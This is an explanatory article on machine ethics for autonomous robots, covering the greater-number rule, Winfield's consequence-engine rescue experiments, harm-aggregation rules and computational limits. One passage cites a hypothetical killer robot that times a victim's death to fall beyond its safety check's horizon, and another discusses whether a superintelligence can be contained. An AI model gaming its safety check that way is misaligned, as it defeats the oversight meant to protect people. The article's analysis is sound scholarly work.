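# Rules that make autonomous systems choose the option better for more people

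## What the rule asks of a machine

Some robots and vehicles choose their actions without direct human control, and a few of those choices affect who gets hurt. For example, a robot on a pavement might detect two people walking towards an open hole, neither of whom is looking. It can get in front of one of them in time, but not both. An option is any action the system could take now, including doing nothing, so the robot has three options. It can go to the first person, go to the second, or stay where it is. The robot's designer has to decide in advance how it chooses.

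The robot could follow the greater-number rule, which is to prefer the option with more favourable consequences for more individuals. This rules out staying put, since either rescue is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Each rescue helps one person, so the choice between them depends on the size of the harm. If the first person is heading for the deep end of the hole and the second for the shallow end, the robot goes to the first. If both face the same fall, the rule doesn't determine which person to rescue, and the designer needs a tie-break.

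In a version with a third person, one person is walking toward the deep end and will break a leg. Two others are walking side by side toward the shallow end and will each twist an ankle. The robot can block only one path. The designers give each predicted injury a harm score, which measures how badly things go for one person, with higher scores being worse. The broken leg scores 10 and each twisted ankle scores 2.

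| Option | What happens | People harmed | Sum of harm scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the deep end | Two twisted ankles | 2 | 4 |
| Block the shallow end | One broken leg | 1 | 10 |
| Stay put | All three injuries | 3 | 14 |

To satisfy "for more individuals", the robot should choose the shallow end, where it spares two people. If "more favourable" means the least harm overall, it should choose the deep end. The rule therefore makes two demands that are sure to agree only when everyone stands to lose the same amount. Precise versions of the rule differ mainly in which demand takes priority when the two conflict.

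### Where the two demands come from

Consequentialists judge whether an action is right by its consequences. Under utilitarianism, the best-known theory of this kind, the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being, with everybody's counting equally. In duty-based ethics, or deontology, an action is right if it follows moral rules or duties, and some of those rules hold even when breaking them would have better results.

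*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 systems, illustrates the difference between consequentialist and deontological ethics with a scene on the subway. Teenagers are harassing an elderly man, and a woman comes to his aid. A consequentialist approves because the pain and humiliation she spares him outweigh the teenagers' lost amusement, while a deontologist approves because she has fulfilled the duty to help people in distress.

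"More favourable consequences" is the consequentialist part of the greater-number rule. "For more individuals" is only loosely utilitarian. A utilitarian adds up well-being and gives no separate weight to the number of people who gain; numbers matter because each extra person usually adds to the sum. In the table above, a utilitarian who accepted the scores would block the deep end and let two people twist their ankles. Someone who insists on blocking the shallow end is still judging by consequences, but not as a utilitarian.

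An act utilitarian applies the calculation to each action separately, while a rule utilitarian looks for the general rules that do the most good in the long run and follows them even when an exception would do better. A designer who programmed the robot always to go to the nearest person, because that saves the most people over many emergencies, would be reasoning as a rule utilitarian. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that nearly all the consequentialist machines in their survey apply the calculation case by case.

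Duty-based ethics supplies constraints on the rule, not the rule itself. A constraint is a moral rule that forbids the system from choosing certain options, even when they would benefit more people. For example, a robot might have a constraint against shoving a bystander into the hole to stop the other walkers. Much of duty-based ethics is hard to carry over into software, though. If John means to mislead Sally about the shortest way to work but tells her the truth by mistake, a Kantian condemns him because his intention was bad. A robot has no intentions of that sort, so a programmer mostly takes the list of rules from the theory.

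### What kind of moral agent this makes

Machine ethics is the study of how machines can take moral considerations into account when making decisions. Its standard classification comes from the philosopher James Moor, whose 2009 essay *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* describes four types of agent. Ethical impact agents have good or bad effects, whether or not anyone planned them, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety or security built into their design, like a cash machine that checks the balance before paying out or a cockpit alarm that sounds near the ground. Explicit ethical agents process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Full ethical agents do this too, but they also have consciousness, intentionality and free will; Moor's main example is normal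 adult humans.

A robot that brakes for any obstacle is an implicit ethical agent, since its designers did all the moral thinking beforehand. A robot that compares options by the greater-number rule may count as an explicit one, depending on the definition. Tolmeijer and colleagues require only that the moral premise be present in the program or its reasoning, which the rule easily satisfies. Moor's own description is stricter, and a machine with a single rule for a single kind of emergency hardly meets it. *Machine Ethics*, a 2019 survey by Winfield, Michael and colleagues, counted five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots and called them "certainly implicit and, arguably, explicit". That hedge seems right, and *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) had already allowed that the two kinds may differ only by degree. The scheme remains in use, and Czyszczoń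 (2025) has reassessed it against the European Union's AI Act.

None of the five is a full ethical agent, and Winfield and colleagues see a far wider gap between that category and the one below it than between any of the others. Moor thought designers did not need to aim for it. He argued that a chess program plays well without consciousness because it gets adequate information about the game and processes it well, and he saw no reason to require more of a robot that makes moral decisions in a limited field.

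Some critics deny that even the explicit label fits. They think these robots only extend the range of safe behaviour, and that "safety plus" would be a better name than ethics. Winfield, who has helped to build laboratory versions of the robot and the hole, and his co-authors reply with the example of a person who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement. They say this keeps the child safe but is also a moral act, because it expresses care for her. They concede that a robot has no such care, and attribute the good intention to its designers. That reply defends the designers better than the robot. The case with two walkers supports a stronger reply. If somebody will fall whatever the robot does, an instruction to keep people safe does not settle which option it should take, so the designer needs a principle for comparing one person's harm with another's.

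A moral philosopher quoted by Winfield and colleagues observed that consequences matter to some extent in any plausible moral theory, even if other things matter too. So a robot that follows this kind of rule is "capable of attending to one kind of moral consideration", which is much less than being able to choose the right action all things considered.

### Writing the principle in, or learning it from cases

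In top-down design, people write a moral principle into the system, which applies it to each situation. In bottom-up design, the system develops its own way of telling better options from worse by learning from cases or rewards, or through simulated evolution. Tolmeijer and colleagues credit this division to Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005). In *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (2007), Wallach classifies utilitarianism, the golden rule and Asimov's laws for robots as top-down, and learning, development and evolution as bottom-up. Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* divides the field in the same way.

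Winfield and colleagues appear to have swapped the terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" in their 2019 survey. They describe the top-down approach as training a machine to recognise and respond to morally challenging situations, and the bottom-up approach as constraining it with predefined rules. They then class GenEth, a program by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, as top-down and the other four demonstrations as bottom-up. Under the original definitions, these labels should be reversed. GenEth learns from pairs of actions in which one is ethically preferable, and Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) list the Andersons' method under bottom-up learning in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*. Winfield also co-authored that paper, so the swap is probably a mistake rather than a rival definition.

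The greater-number rule suits top-down design because it is already a short general principle. A machine could also learn it bottom-up. If it were trained on thousands of emergencies in which people had marked the better choice, it might come to favour the larger group without anyone stating the rule. The two machines could act alike on the training cases but differently on a new one. Tolmeijer and colleagues consider the top-down system more predictable, though something can be lost when programmers turn a loose human principle into code. A learning system may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike its examples. Charisi and colleagues also describe a hybrid system that begins with a set of rules or values and modifies them.

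### From Bentham's sum to the first programs

The idea of calculating the right action is much older than computers. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described a way to do it. Someone using his method estimates the pleasures and pains an act will bring to each person it affects, considering their intensity, duration and certainty, among other things. They then weigh each person's pleasures against that person's pains and add up the results. Bentham offered this as a standard to keep in view, and did not expect anyone to do the full calculation before every moral judgement.

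The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories of the 1940s follow three ranked laws. A robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm; it must obey human orders unless that breaks the first law; and it must protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Moor pointed out that the first law, applied thoroughly, might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm. The law also doesn't take into account how many people would be harmed, and a robot that has time to reach only one of two walkers in danger breaks it whatever it does. In 1985 Asimov added a law protecting humanity as a whole and ranked it above the other three, but Wallach notes that this did nothing to remove the dilemmas.

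Working programs followed in the 2000s. In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit saw a practical need for the field because driverless trains already ran at airports and on some metro lines, and one might some day have five workers on one track and a child on the other. They listed work presented at a 2005 symposium on machine ethics, including a program that learned how to weigh duties when asking patients for informed consent, a neural network for evaluating ethical decisions and a method for mechanising the logic of obligation.

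The closest precursor of the greater-number rule from those years is Jeremy, a program the Andersons named after Bentham. For each person an action would affect, it multiplied the intensity, duration and probability of the pleasure or displeasure. It then added the results and recommended the action with the highest total. The user typed in estimates of these quantities, but a robot on a pavement has to produce them itself.

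### The steps inside the system

A system that follows the greater-number rule in practice must therefore perform several tasks, which are worth distinguishing because each can fail separately.

1. List the options. A robot can move in endlessly many ways, so its software has to cut these down to a few candidates. Doing nothing belongs on the list, because a decision not to act is also a moral choice.

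2. Predict the outcome of each option, meaning what will happen to each affected individual. Allen and colleagues warn that the consequences of any action are essentially limitless, so the designer must decide how far ahead to look. The system also has to perceive who is at risk and how badly; a frail person stands to lose more from the same fall.

3. Score each outcome for each person. Philosophers' puzzles often count only deaths. Health economists have finer measures, such as years of life weighted by health, and changing the measure can change the winning option.

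4. Combine the scores into one ranking of the options, a step known as aggregation. The last two columns of the table above are two ways of doing it, and they produce different winners. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that simply summing the scores may be inappropriate even when every one of them is sound.

5. Apply the constraints. If the robot could reach the deep end only by knocking over a cyclist, a constraint might strike that option out whatever its total. Allen and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which the system may never violate, from soft ones, which may stretch in pursuit of other goals. A designer can also put this step earlier, so that forbidden options never enter the comparison.

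6. Act. Some of the systems in the 2020 survey stop at a judgement or hand the chosen action to a person, while others carry it out. Even those usually run under human supervision, with a person able to step in, though a robot with a second to spare before someone falls will have acted before anyone does.

7. Explain the choice. The system can keep a record of the options it compared, the injuries it predicted, the scores and any constraint that applied. Moor thought justifications would be better evidence of a robot's competence than a match with human decisions, because people disagree about ethics so often. If the robot blocks the shallow end and a walker breaks a leg, the record should let an investigator tell whether it misjudged the depth of the hole or did exactly what its designers intended.

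## How the system predicts what each option does to people

The robot beside the hole has to predict, for each path it could take, where it and both walkers will be a few seconds later and who will have fallen in. Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory has built robots that do this and tested them on almost the same scene. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), an essay for the robotics site Robohub, Winfield argued that judging options by their consequences is practical because a robot can estimate consequences by simulation, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that acts from duty or virtue.

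### Inside the consequence engine

The group calls its design a consequence engine. This is a component that simulates each option, evaluates the predicted outcomes and passes on only the acceptable options. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, showed that even a simple robot can act in real time on predictions about itself and another robot. The engine relies on an internal model, which is a simulation of the robot and its surroundings that the robot's own control system runs while the robot is moving. It works in a loop:

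1. A tracker locates the robot, the people and the hazards, and sets the simulation to their present positions and headings.
2. The engine takes one option from the list and simulates the robot carrying it out while the simulated people keep moving.
3. An evaluator records the outcome for each actor, including the robot, as a number.
4. The engine repeats this for every other option.
5. A separate part, the safety/ethical logic, uses the outcomes to pick the acceptable options, and the robot's ordinary controller selects from those.

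Winfield and colleagues illustrate the record with a robot that has four options while one person walks towards a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Option | Outcome for the robot | Outcome for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

A robot that looked only at its own column would go left or stand still. Going right is best in the person's column, because the robot then bumps into her before she reaches the hole. In this example, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the logic outputs the options that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it outputs whichever option is least bad for the person.

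The engine runs alongside the main control loop, and the robot can drive around without it. An article on Robohub describes the engine as a governor, which blocks bad options and leaves the controller to choose among the rest. In the table, though, blocking the bad options leaves only one, so the engine in effect makes the choice.

The form of the record affects which moral rules a designer can apply to it later. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine in software that allows formal proofs about its choices. Their version labels outcomes by type of actor, as in "human, hole", and doesn't distinguish one human from another. If an option leads to one collision and one fall, the record doesn't show whether one person suffers both or two people suffer one each. The harm scores add up to the same total either way, but a rule that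 counts injured people can't be applied without this information. Dennis and colleagues point out that a type can contain a single individual, so a designer can give each person a separate entry.

The 2014 version ran on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. The simulator needed more computing power than an e-puck has, so the team ran it on a laptop linked to the robot by WiFi. An overhead motion-tracking system supplied each robot's position. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm on each side, in an arena of 220 cm by 180 cm. The team had written the surroundings into the simulation beforehand, so the robot could not have responded to changes in them.

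Every half second the engine started again from the latest positions. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds in each half second. The team chose to look 10 seconds ahead, which let the engine test about 30 options each time. Each option was a point the robot could move to, on a 6 by 5 grid covering a square metre around the hole and the goal. Looking 20 seconds ahead would have halved the number of options.

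The system used a crude model of other people, in which they continued in a straight line at their present speed. The frequent restarts partly made up for this, because the error shrank as the robot got closer to the person.

### One person in danger, then two

In the first trial, the robot was alone, with a hole between it and its goal, and it steered round the hole every time. The team then added a second e-puck to stand in for a person. The second robot drove straight at the hole, which it couldn't detect, but it avoided obstacles, so the first robot could make it swerve by getting in its way. The first robot rescued it in every run, though Winfield and colleagues don't give the number of runs.

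In the third trial, two stand-ins started the same distance from the hole and headed for it. Over 33 runs, the rescuer saved at least one of them about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time, figures that Dennis and colleagues repeat. That works out to at least one saved in 19 runs, including 3 in which both were saved, and neither saved in the other 14.

In one of the failures, the engine had detected danger to both stand-ins by about 6 seconds into the run. Two seconds later, the rescuer still hadn't committed to either. By 10.5 seconds it was too late to rescue either one, and the rescuer then turned round and continued to its own goal. Winfield (2014), in the blog post *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, shows a similar run and jokes about its "really great dithering".

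The engine had correctly predicted that both stand-ins were in danger. But their positions were symmetrical, so neither rescue scored better than the other. The engine compared the options afresh every half second, with no memory of earlier cycles, so a small movement could reverse its choice. Noise also explains the successes, because the robots never started at exactly the same places or moments. Sometimes the engine detected danger to one stand-in a cycle before the other, and the rescuer set off. Once it had saved that one, the situation was like the second trial, and it could save the other too if there was time.

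The 58% therefore mostly measures how often chance broke the tie, and is a poor guide to how well such a robot could rescue people. Even a rule such as "go to the one on the left" would probably have raised the figure, provided the robot stuck to its choice. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a tie-break because they thought choosing one was a matter for ethics, not engineering. That is a fair reason for not deciding who gets saved, but a weaker one for not making sure that somebody does. The greater-number rule already ranks either rescue above no rescue, so a robot that keeps switching between two people until both have fallen fails to follow that rule.

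### Humanoid robots and a shouted warning

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the design to small humanoid NAO robots and gave it a much shorter list of options. Two tables in the arena marked possible destinations, and the experimenters designated one as dangerous. About once a second, the rescuer inferred where the stand-in was heading by comparing the direction of the stand-in's gaze with the direction of each table. It then listed up to five places it could go: the two tables and three points on the stand-in's predicted path. It dropped any place it couldn't reach before the stand-in did.

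For each remaining option, the rescuer extended both robots' paths in straight lines. If the paths brought them within half a metre of each other, the simulation stopped them both there. The rescuer recorded where each robot would end up, and treated a robot as less safe the closer it finished to the dangerous table.

The same program ran in four experiments, with five trials each:

- The stand-in stayed where it was and gave no order. The rescuer, which had started with the dangerous table as its goal, went to the safe one.
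- The stand-in stayed where it was but ordered the rescuer to the dangerous table, and the rescuer went.
- The stand-in walked towards danger. The rescuer intercepted it, although this took the rescuer closer to the danger than the stand-in got.
- The stand-in ordered the rescuer to the safe table and then walked towards danger itself. The rescuer intercepted it first and carried out the order afterwards.

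These successes owe a lot to an accurate model of the person. The experimenters had programmed the stand-in to behave as the model assumed, walking in a straight line at less than half the rescuer's speed and stopping at half a metre. A real pedestrian might step round the robot instead. Vanderelst and Winfield think the model of the human may be the hardest part of the system to build. They argue that a robot with a narrow job needs only a narrow model, and give the example of a nursing robot that estimates a patient's comfort while lifting her out of bed.

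In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018), the rescuer can also revise its model of the person's stand-in. By default it classes the stand-in as "irresponsible", meaning unaware of the danger. It can call out "danger!", and if the stand-in replies "ok, understood", the rescuer reclassifies it as "responsible" and lets it continue towards the danger zone. The reclassification changes the predicted outcome even though the stand-in's position and speed are the same as before.

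Winfield gives no run count or success rate for the warning, so it is only a demonstration. It does suggest an easy way to help more people. If a robot has time to reach only one of two walkers, a shout might be enough for the other. The risk is that the second walker answers without understanding the warning, and the robot then leaves them to fall.

The dilemma with two people had much the same result as it did with the e-pucks. In three of five trials, the humanoid rescuer, which Winfield calls "pathologically indecisive", set off towards one stand-in and then switched to the other. Vanderelst and Winfield had tried to prevent needless switching by having the system enforce the best option only if it beat the next best by a set margin. Winfield reports that the trials with two stand-ins used identical code, so this threshold was apparently not enough.

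### Actual and expected consequences

In these experiments, the e-puck had time to simulate each option only once, and the engine treated the predicted outcome as certain. Most real rescues are uncertain, so a designer also has to decide how the system should handle probabilities.

Suppose a robot can either save two people for certain or take an option with a 50% chance of saving five people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The expected number of people saved by the gamble is the probability of success multiplied by the number saved, or 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. This is more than 2, so the robot should gamble if it goes by expected consequences. If the gamble fails, everybody dies, and the robot has taken the option with the worse actual consequences.

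*Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) calls these two standards actualism and probabilism. Only probabilism can guide a choice, because the robot has to act before the actual consequences exist. Investigators start from what happened, so they would need the robot's estimates from before the event to tell whether it decided badly or was unlucky.

The decision can depend heavily on how accurate those estimates are. If the chance of saving five people is 40%, that option ties with the certain rescue of two, and at 35% the certain rescue is better. A robot could estimate the chance by simulating the same option many times from slightly different starting points. If the e-puck's engine had split its 30 simulations equally among three options, each would have had 10 runs. When the true chance is 50%, an estimate from 10 runs is typically off by about 16 percentage points,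 which is enough to reverse the choice.

An expected number also leaves out how the risks are connected. If the five people each had an independent 50% chance of being saved, the expected number would still be 2.5, but the chance of losing all five would fall from 1 in 2 to 1 in 32. A cautious designer might want the robot to treat these cases differently. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, considers a rule that picks the option with the best worst case, here the two certain rescues. Both rules need about the same amount of computing, so designers have to choose between them on moral grounds.

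### Finding the people and looking far enough ahead

Overhead cameras supplied the positions in Winfield's experiments, but a robot on a pavement has to find people itself. In *Machine Ethics: Do Androids Dream of Being Good People?*, Génova, Moreno and González (2023) argue that a robot with a duty to protect humans must first be able to recognise them. Their examples are a shape moving in the shadows at the roadside and decoys in war. They conclude that programmers would first have to solve the general problem of telling which beings deserve respect.

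That seems too demanding for a pavement robot. If the robot's sensors indicate a 70% chance that a shape is a person, it can count the shape as 0.7 of a person at risk and carry on. But perception errors matter more when the system chooses by counting people. If the detector misses one of three people standing close together, the system will treat that group as equal to a pair elsewhere.

Any limit on how far ahead the simulation runs leaves some harms out. Génova and colleagues imagine a killer robot that arranges for its victim to die a week later, after the period its safety check covers. If the check covered a month or a year, the robot could still arrange a death after that.

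A short horizon can also cause harm without any scheming. Dennis and colleagues reproduced the hole scene on a 5-by-5 grid, where each of two simulated people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The robot couldn't detect any danger until somebody had moved, so it always moved first to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its own goal. This sometimes left the hole between the robot and one of the people, blocking its straight path to that person. If the robot had allowed for where the people might go next, it might have waited on their side.

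The preprint *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) treats short horizons as a general limitation of consequence engines and related designs, which judge single actions or short plans. Newer versions of these designs combine learned risk assessment with symbolic reasoning about obligations. The preprint instead proposes judging whole courses of behaviour and keeping a running total of how far the system has departed from what is acceptable. This total could reveal small harms that add up over many decisions, but it would not by itself let the robot predict further ahead.

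### When other people react

The straight-line model works best when people aren't paying attention to the robot. Winfield's 2018 paper describes a test in which one robot with a consequence engine travelled down a corridor among five robots that had only obstacle avoidance. It modelled the others as moving straight ahead unless something blocked them. The robot travelled slightly farther and needed extra computing for its simulations, but the chance of another robot coming inside its safety radius fell to zero.

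The model works less well when the other party is also predicting. Winfield's group had two robots with the same engine approach each other, and in four of five runs they passed without difficulty. In the other run, each predicted that the other would go straight on, so both turned at the same moment into each other's path. They then sidestepped back and forth, as people do in corridors, before getting past.

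In a more ambitious approach, the robot runs its whole engine from the other party's position, as if the other party were a copy of itself. Winfield describes robots that use this method to infer each other's goals. It suits robots of the same design, but people don't choose their steps the way a NAO does. It also requires more simulations, since the robot has to work through the other party's options as well as its own.

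A system that judges options by their consequences needs some view of what others will do before it can score them. Bench-Capon shows this with the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, in which an agent can work or play in summer and needs food in winter. Playing gives more pleasure at first, but the player survives only if somebody else has worked and is willing to share. Similarly, if a bystander is about to grab one of the two walkers, the robot should go to the other. Two rescue robots with identical software might both go to the same person.

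### The cost of planning several moves

Comparing twice as many single actions takes only twice as much work. Stenseke shows that the work grows much faster when a system has to compare plans made up of several actions. Four possible actions, each used at most once, can be combined in 15 ways. The order often matters too, since shouting and then running may have a different result from running and then shouting. Counting each order separately gives 64 plans. Ten actions give 9,864,100. At the e-puck's rate of 60 simulations a second, simulating them all would take almost two days, assuming that a plan takes no longer to simulate than a single action.

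A much faster computer lets the system consider only a few more actions. In half a second, the e-puck's simulator could test all 15 ordered plans that can be made from three actions. A simulator 100 times as fast could test about 3,000 plans in the same time, enough to cover six actions but not seven.

These counts assume that the system can look up the value of any plan in a single step. In practice, it has to calculate the probabilities of different outcomes from a network of causes and effects. Computing those probabilities exactly is NP-hard if the network can have any shape, which means that computer scientists don't expect any method to stay fast on every case as the network grows. Stenseke notes that even approximating them is NP-hard in general. The calculation is much easier for some restricted networks, such as a chain in which each event depends only on the one before, but a designer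 who uses a chain for speed can't be sure that it matches the real situation.

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. The results support this if "perfect" means finding the best option in every case, however large. They matter much less for the robot beside the hole, which makes one decision among three options, and Stenseke accepts that small inputs may cause no trouble in practice. The usual remedy is to consider fewer options, as the NAO experiments did with a maximum of five, but the shorter list may leave out the best rescue.

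### Is preventing harm undecidable?

Some critics make the stronger claim that no computer can reliably tell whether an action will cause harm. Génova and colleagues raise this objection against robots that follow Asimov's first law, relying on a theorem about superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more intelligent than any human. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) proved that the "harming problem" is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program and input whether running the program will harm humans.

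The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. For any program and input, someone could write a new program that first runs the original in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if the original stops, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a program will cause harm could also tell whether any program will stop. Turing's result rules this out, so no such algorithm can exist.

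The theorem requires the checker to handle every possible program, including ones that may run forever. The e-puck's engine only simulates about 30 options for 10 seconds each, so it always gets an answer. Alfonseca and colleagues note that engineers already verify restricted classes of programs in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. They argue that such restrictions would be useless for a superintelligence, which would have to run arbitrary programs and take in the state of the whole world, but a robot that guards a hole doesn't need to do either.

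A checker can also avoid the theorem by sometimes returning "unsure" and blocking the action whenever it does. This works well for a robot arm that can safely stop, but less well beside the hole, where standing still can also harm people.

The e-puck's prediction still covers only the next 10 seconds of a simulation. The simulation may include the wrong number of people, or a walker may turn unexpectedly. An injury in the eleventh second isn't recorded, so any option that leads to it can score as safe.

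## How effects on many people are combined

The consequence engine produces a table with a harm score for each person under each option, which the robot's software must use to rank the options. Vanderelst and Winfield point out that how the software combines the predicted outcomes into a single value determines which ethical rules the robot follows. Two robots with the same sensors and predictions can therefore do opposite things if they combine the outcomes differently.

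In a new version of the hole scene, one person is walking towards the hole, and the robot can save her by closing a gate across the path. To reach the gate in time, it has to push through k bystanders, bumping each at low speed. Under option X, the robot stays where it is and she falls. Under option Y, it closes the gate and bumps k people. As before, being safe scores 0, a low-speed collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10.

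### Five ways to rank two options

In these formulas, h(a, i) is the harm score of person i under option a.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Total-harm rule | Choose the option with the lowest sum of h(a, i) over all i |
| Head-count rule | Choose the option with the fewest people for whom h(a, i) > 0 |
| Worst-off rule | Choose the option whose largest h(a, i) is lowest |
| Pareto comparison | a is better than b if h(a, i) ≤ h(b, i) for everyone and h(a, i) < h(b, i) for at least one person |
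| Pairwise majority | a beats b if more people have h(a, i) < h(b, i) than have h(b, i) < h(a, i) |

For the gate, they give these results:

| Bystanders | Sum of scores | People harmed | Worst score | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | X 10, Y 4: choose Y | 1 each: tie | X 10, Y 4: choose Y | 1 to 1: tie |
| k = 2 | X 10, Y 8: choose Y | X 1, Y 2: choose X | X 10, Y 4: choose Y | 2 to 1 for X |
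| k = 3 | X 10, Y 12: choose X | X 1, Y 3: choose X | X 10, Y 4: choose Y | 3 to 1 for X |

With two bystanders, a system following the total-harm rule closes the gate, while one following the head-count rule lets the walker fall. With three bystanders, the total-harm rule also has the system let the walker fall. Under the worst-off rule, the system closes the gate however many bystanders there are, because nobody then does worse than a 4. Pareto comparison never ranks the two options, because closing the gate is better for the walker but worse for every bystander.

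Two of these rules fail even in simpler scenes. In the earlier example with four options, the robot bumps a walker to keep her out of the hole. She comes to some harm whether she is bumped or falls, so the head-count rule rates the two outcomes equally. The worst-off rule fails when there are two walkers and the robot can reach only one. Somebody falls whatever the robot does, so the worst score is always 10, and staying put ties with a rescue. Designers can repair both rules by adding a second step. The head-count rule can use the total to break ties, and the worst-off rule can compare the second-worst-off person, then the third.

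The head-count rule and pairwise majority give the same answer about the gate when k is 2 or 3, but they can differ in other cases. Suppose one option bumps three people, while another lets two of them fall and leaves the third unharmed. The head-count rule chooses the second option because it harms fewer people. Pairwise majority chooses the first because two of the three people would rather be bumped than fall.

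*Dialogues on Moral Theories* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2018) formally defines total welfare, Pareto and worst-off tests, but applies them to whole sets of norms, which are a community's standards for what people must, may or must not do. In the paper's framework, software agents propose these sets for their society, and each set has a value for every agent and another for the group.

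Judging norms instead of single actions can change the result. Suppose the same three people meet the gate many times, and each is the walker equally often. Each person's average score per emergency, where lower is better, is 10/3 (about 3.3) if the robot never closes the gate and 8/3 (about 2.7) if it always does. Everybody does better if the robot always closes the gate, so Pareto comparison can rank the two norms even though it couldn't rank the two actions. With four people, three of them bystanders each time, the average is 2.5 if the robot never closes the gate and 3 if it always does. Everybody then does better if the robot never closes it, and even the worst-off rule favours leaving it open.

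### When a majority goes in a circle

"Better for more people" could mean that one option beats another if most of the people affected do better under it. This reading can fail to produce a ranking. In the next example, the numbers are benefits, so higher is better.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

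Persons 2 and 3 do better under B than under A, persons 1 and 3 do better under C than under B, and persons 1 and 2 do better under A than under C. So for every option, another is better for two of the three people. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this kind of cycle in the 18th century as a problem for elections.

Suppose a robot's software compares two options, keeps the winner and compares it with the third. If it starts with A and B, B wins but then loses to C, so the robot does C. If it starts with B and C, it ends up with A, and if it starts with A and C, it ends up with B. The order in which a programmer happened to list the options therefore determines who gets the benefit of 3.

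A robot that repeated the comparison every half second might keep switching from A to B to C and back to A, and perfect predictions would not prevent this. The e-puck switched back and forth between two walkers for a different reason, because small movements could break a tie either way.

A rule that gives each option a single number can't rank options in a cycle, because numbers have an order. In this example, the total is 6 and the worst-off person gets 1 under every option, so the total-harm and worst-off rules would both need a tie-break. Any fixed tie-break would stop the switching.

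### Adding scores in order of priority

The software that Dennis and colleagues wrote combines a sum with strict priority, meaning that a lower consideration counts only between options that tie on every higher one. Its designer supplies a list of types of actor in order of importance, such as humans and then robots, and a harm score for each kind of outcome. A selection function then works through the list:

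1. It takes the first type and, for each option, adds up the scores of all the outcomes predicted for actors of that type.
2. It keeps the options with the lowest sum and discards the rest.
3. It takes the next type and repeats the process with the options that remain.
4. At the end of the list, it passes the surviving options to the robot, which picks the one that brings it closest to its goal.

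In the earlier example with four options, only bumping the walker remains after the first round, so the robot's own score of 4 for the collision is never used in the comparison.

Dennis and colleagues say they add up the scores partly to minimise the number of people harmed, but their formula minimises total harm instead. With two bystanders at the gate, it compares 8 with 10 and closes the gate, which harms two people instead of one.

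The physical e-pucks gave each option a single weighted score based on how close it took the robot to its goal, whether it endangered the robot, whether it endangered one of the people, and how close it took the robot to the people. The robot chose the option with the highest score. With such a score, a large enough advantage on one factor can outweigh a disadvantage on another.

A simplified version with only two parts shows how the weights affect the choice. If the robot's harm counts as much as the walker's, bumping her gives a total harm of 4 + 4 = 8. Standing still gives 10, because the robot is safe but she falls, so the robot should bump her. If the robot's harm counts twice as much, bumping her gives 4 + 8 = 12, and the robot should stand still. The choice changes when the robot's harm counts one and a half times as much as hers.

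Dennis and colleagues note that suitable weights can reproduce strict priority, and that the e-pucks' weights did so. With the scores 0, 4 and 10, any two different totals for the humans are at least 2 apart. If the robot's own score can't exceed 10, any weight above 5 on the human total always puts people first. This guarantee depends on the scale, so if someone later added a score of 0.1 for a near miss, the weight would have to exceed 100.

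Strict priority can also rule out actions that might be acceptable. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that could avoid its own destruction by moving "too close" to a person. Their selection function rejects this if another option would leave the person completely undisturbed, because it puts avoiding any human harm, however slight, ahead of the robot's survival.

### Jeremy's arithmetic

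Jeremy, the Andersons' program for act utilitarianism, adds up pleasure and displeasure instead of harm scores. In the full formula, intensity runs from 2 to −2 and duration can be counted in days:

Total net pleasure = sum over all affected people of (intensity × duration × probability)

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a version that has simpler inputs and leaves out duration. The user enters an action and the name of each person it affects. For each person, the user picks one of five levels from "very pleasurable" to "very displeasurable" and one of three likelihoods, which the program converts to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the value of each level by its likelihood, adds up the products for everyone affected, and shows the action with the highest total, or several if they tie.

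In the gate example, a user might enter the walker's fall into Jeremy as very displeasurable and very likely, which gives −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. A bump to a bystander that is somewhat displeasurable and very likely gives −1 × 0.8 = −0.8. With two bystanders, Jeremy reports a tie, whereas the 4-and-10 scale favours closing the gate. With three, Jeremy recommends letting the walker fall.

Adding duration back raises the number of bystanders needed for a tie from 2 to 120 if a bump hurts for one day and the fall causes 60 days of pain. The fall then scores −2 × 60 × 0.8 = −96, while each bump still scores −0.8.

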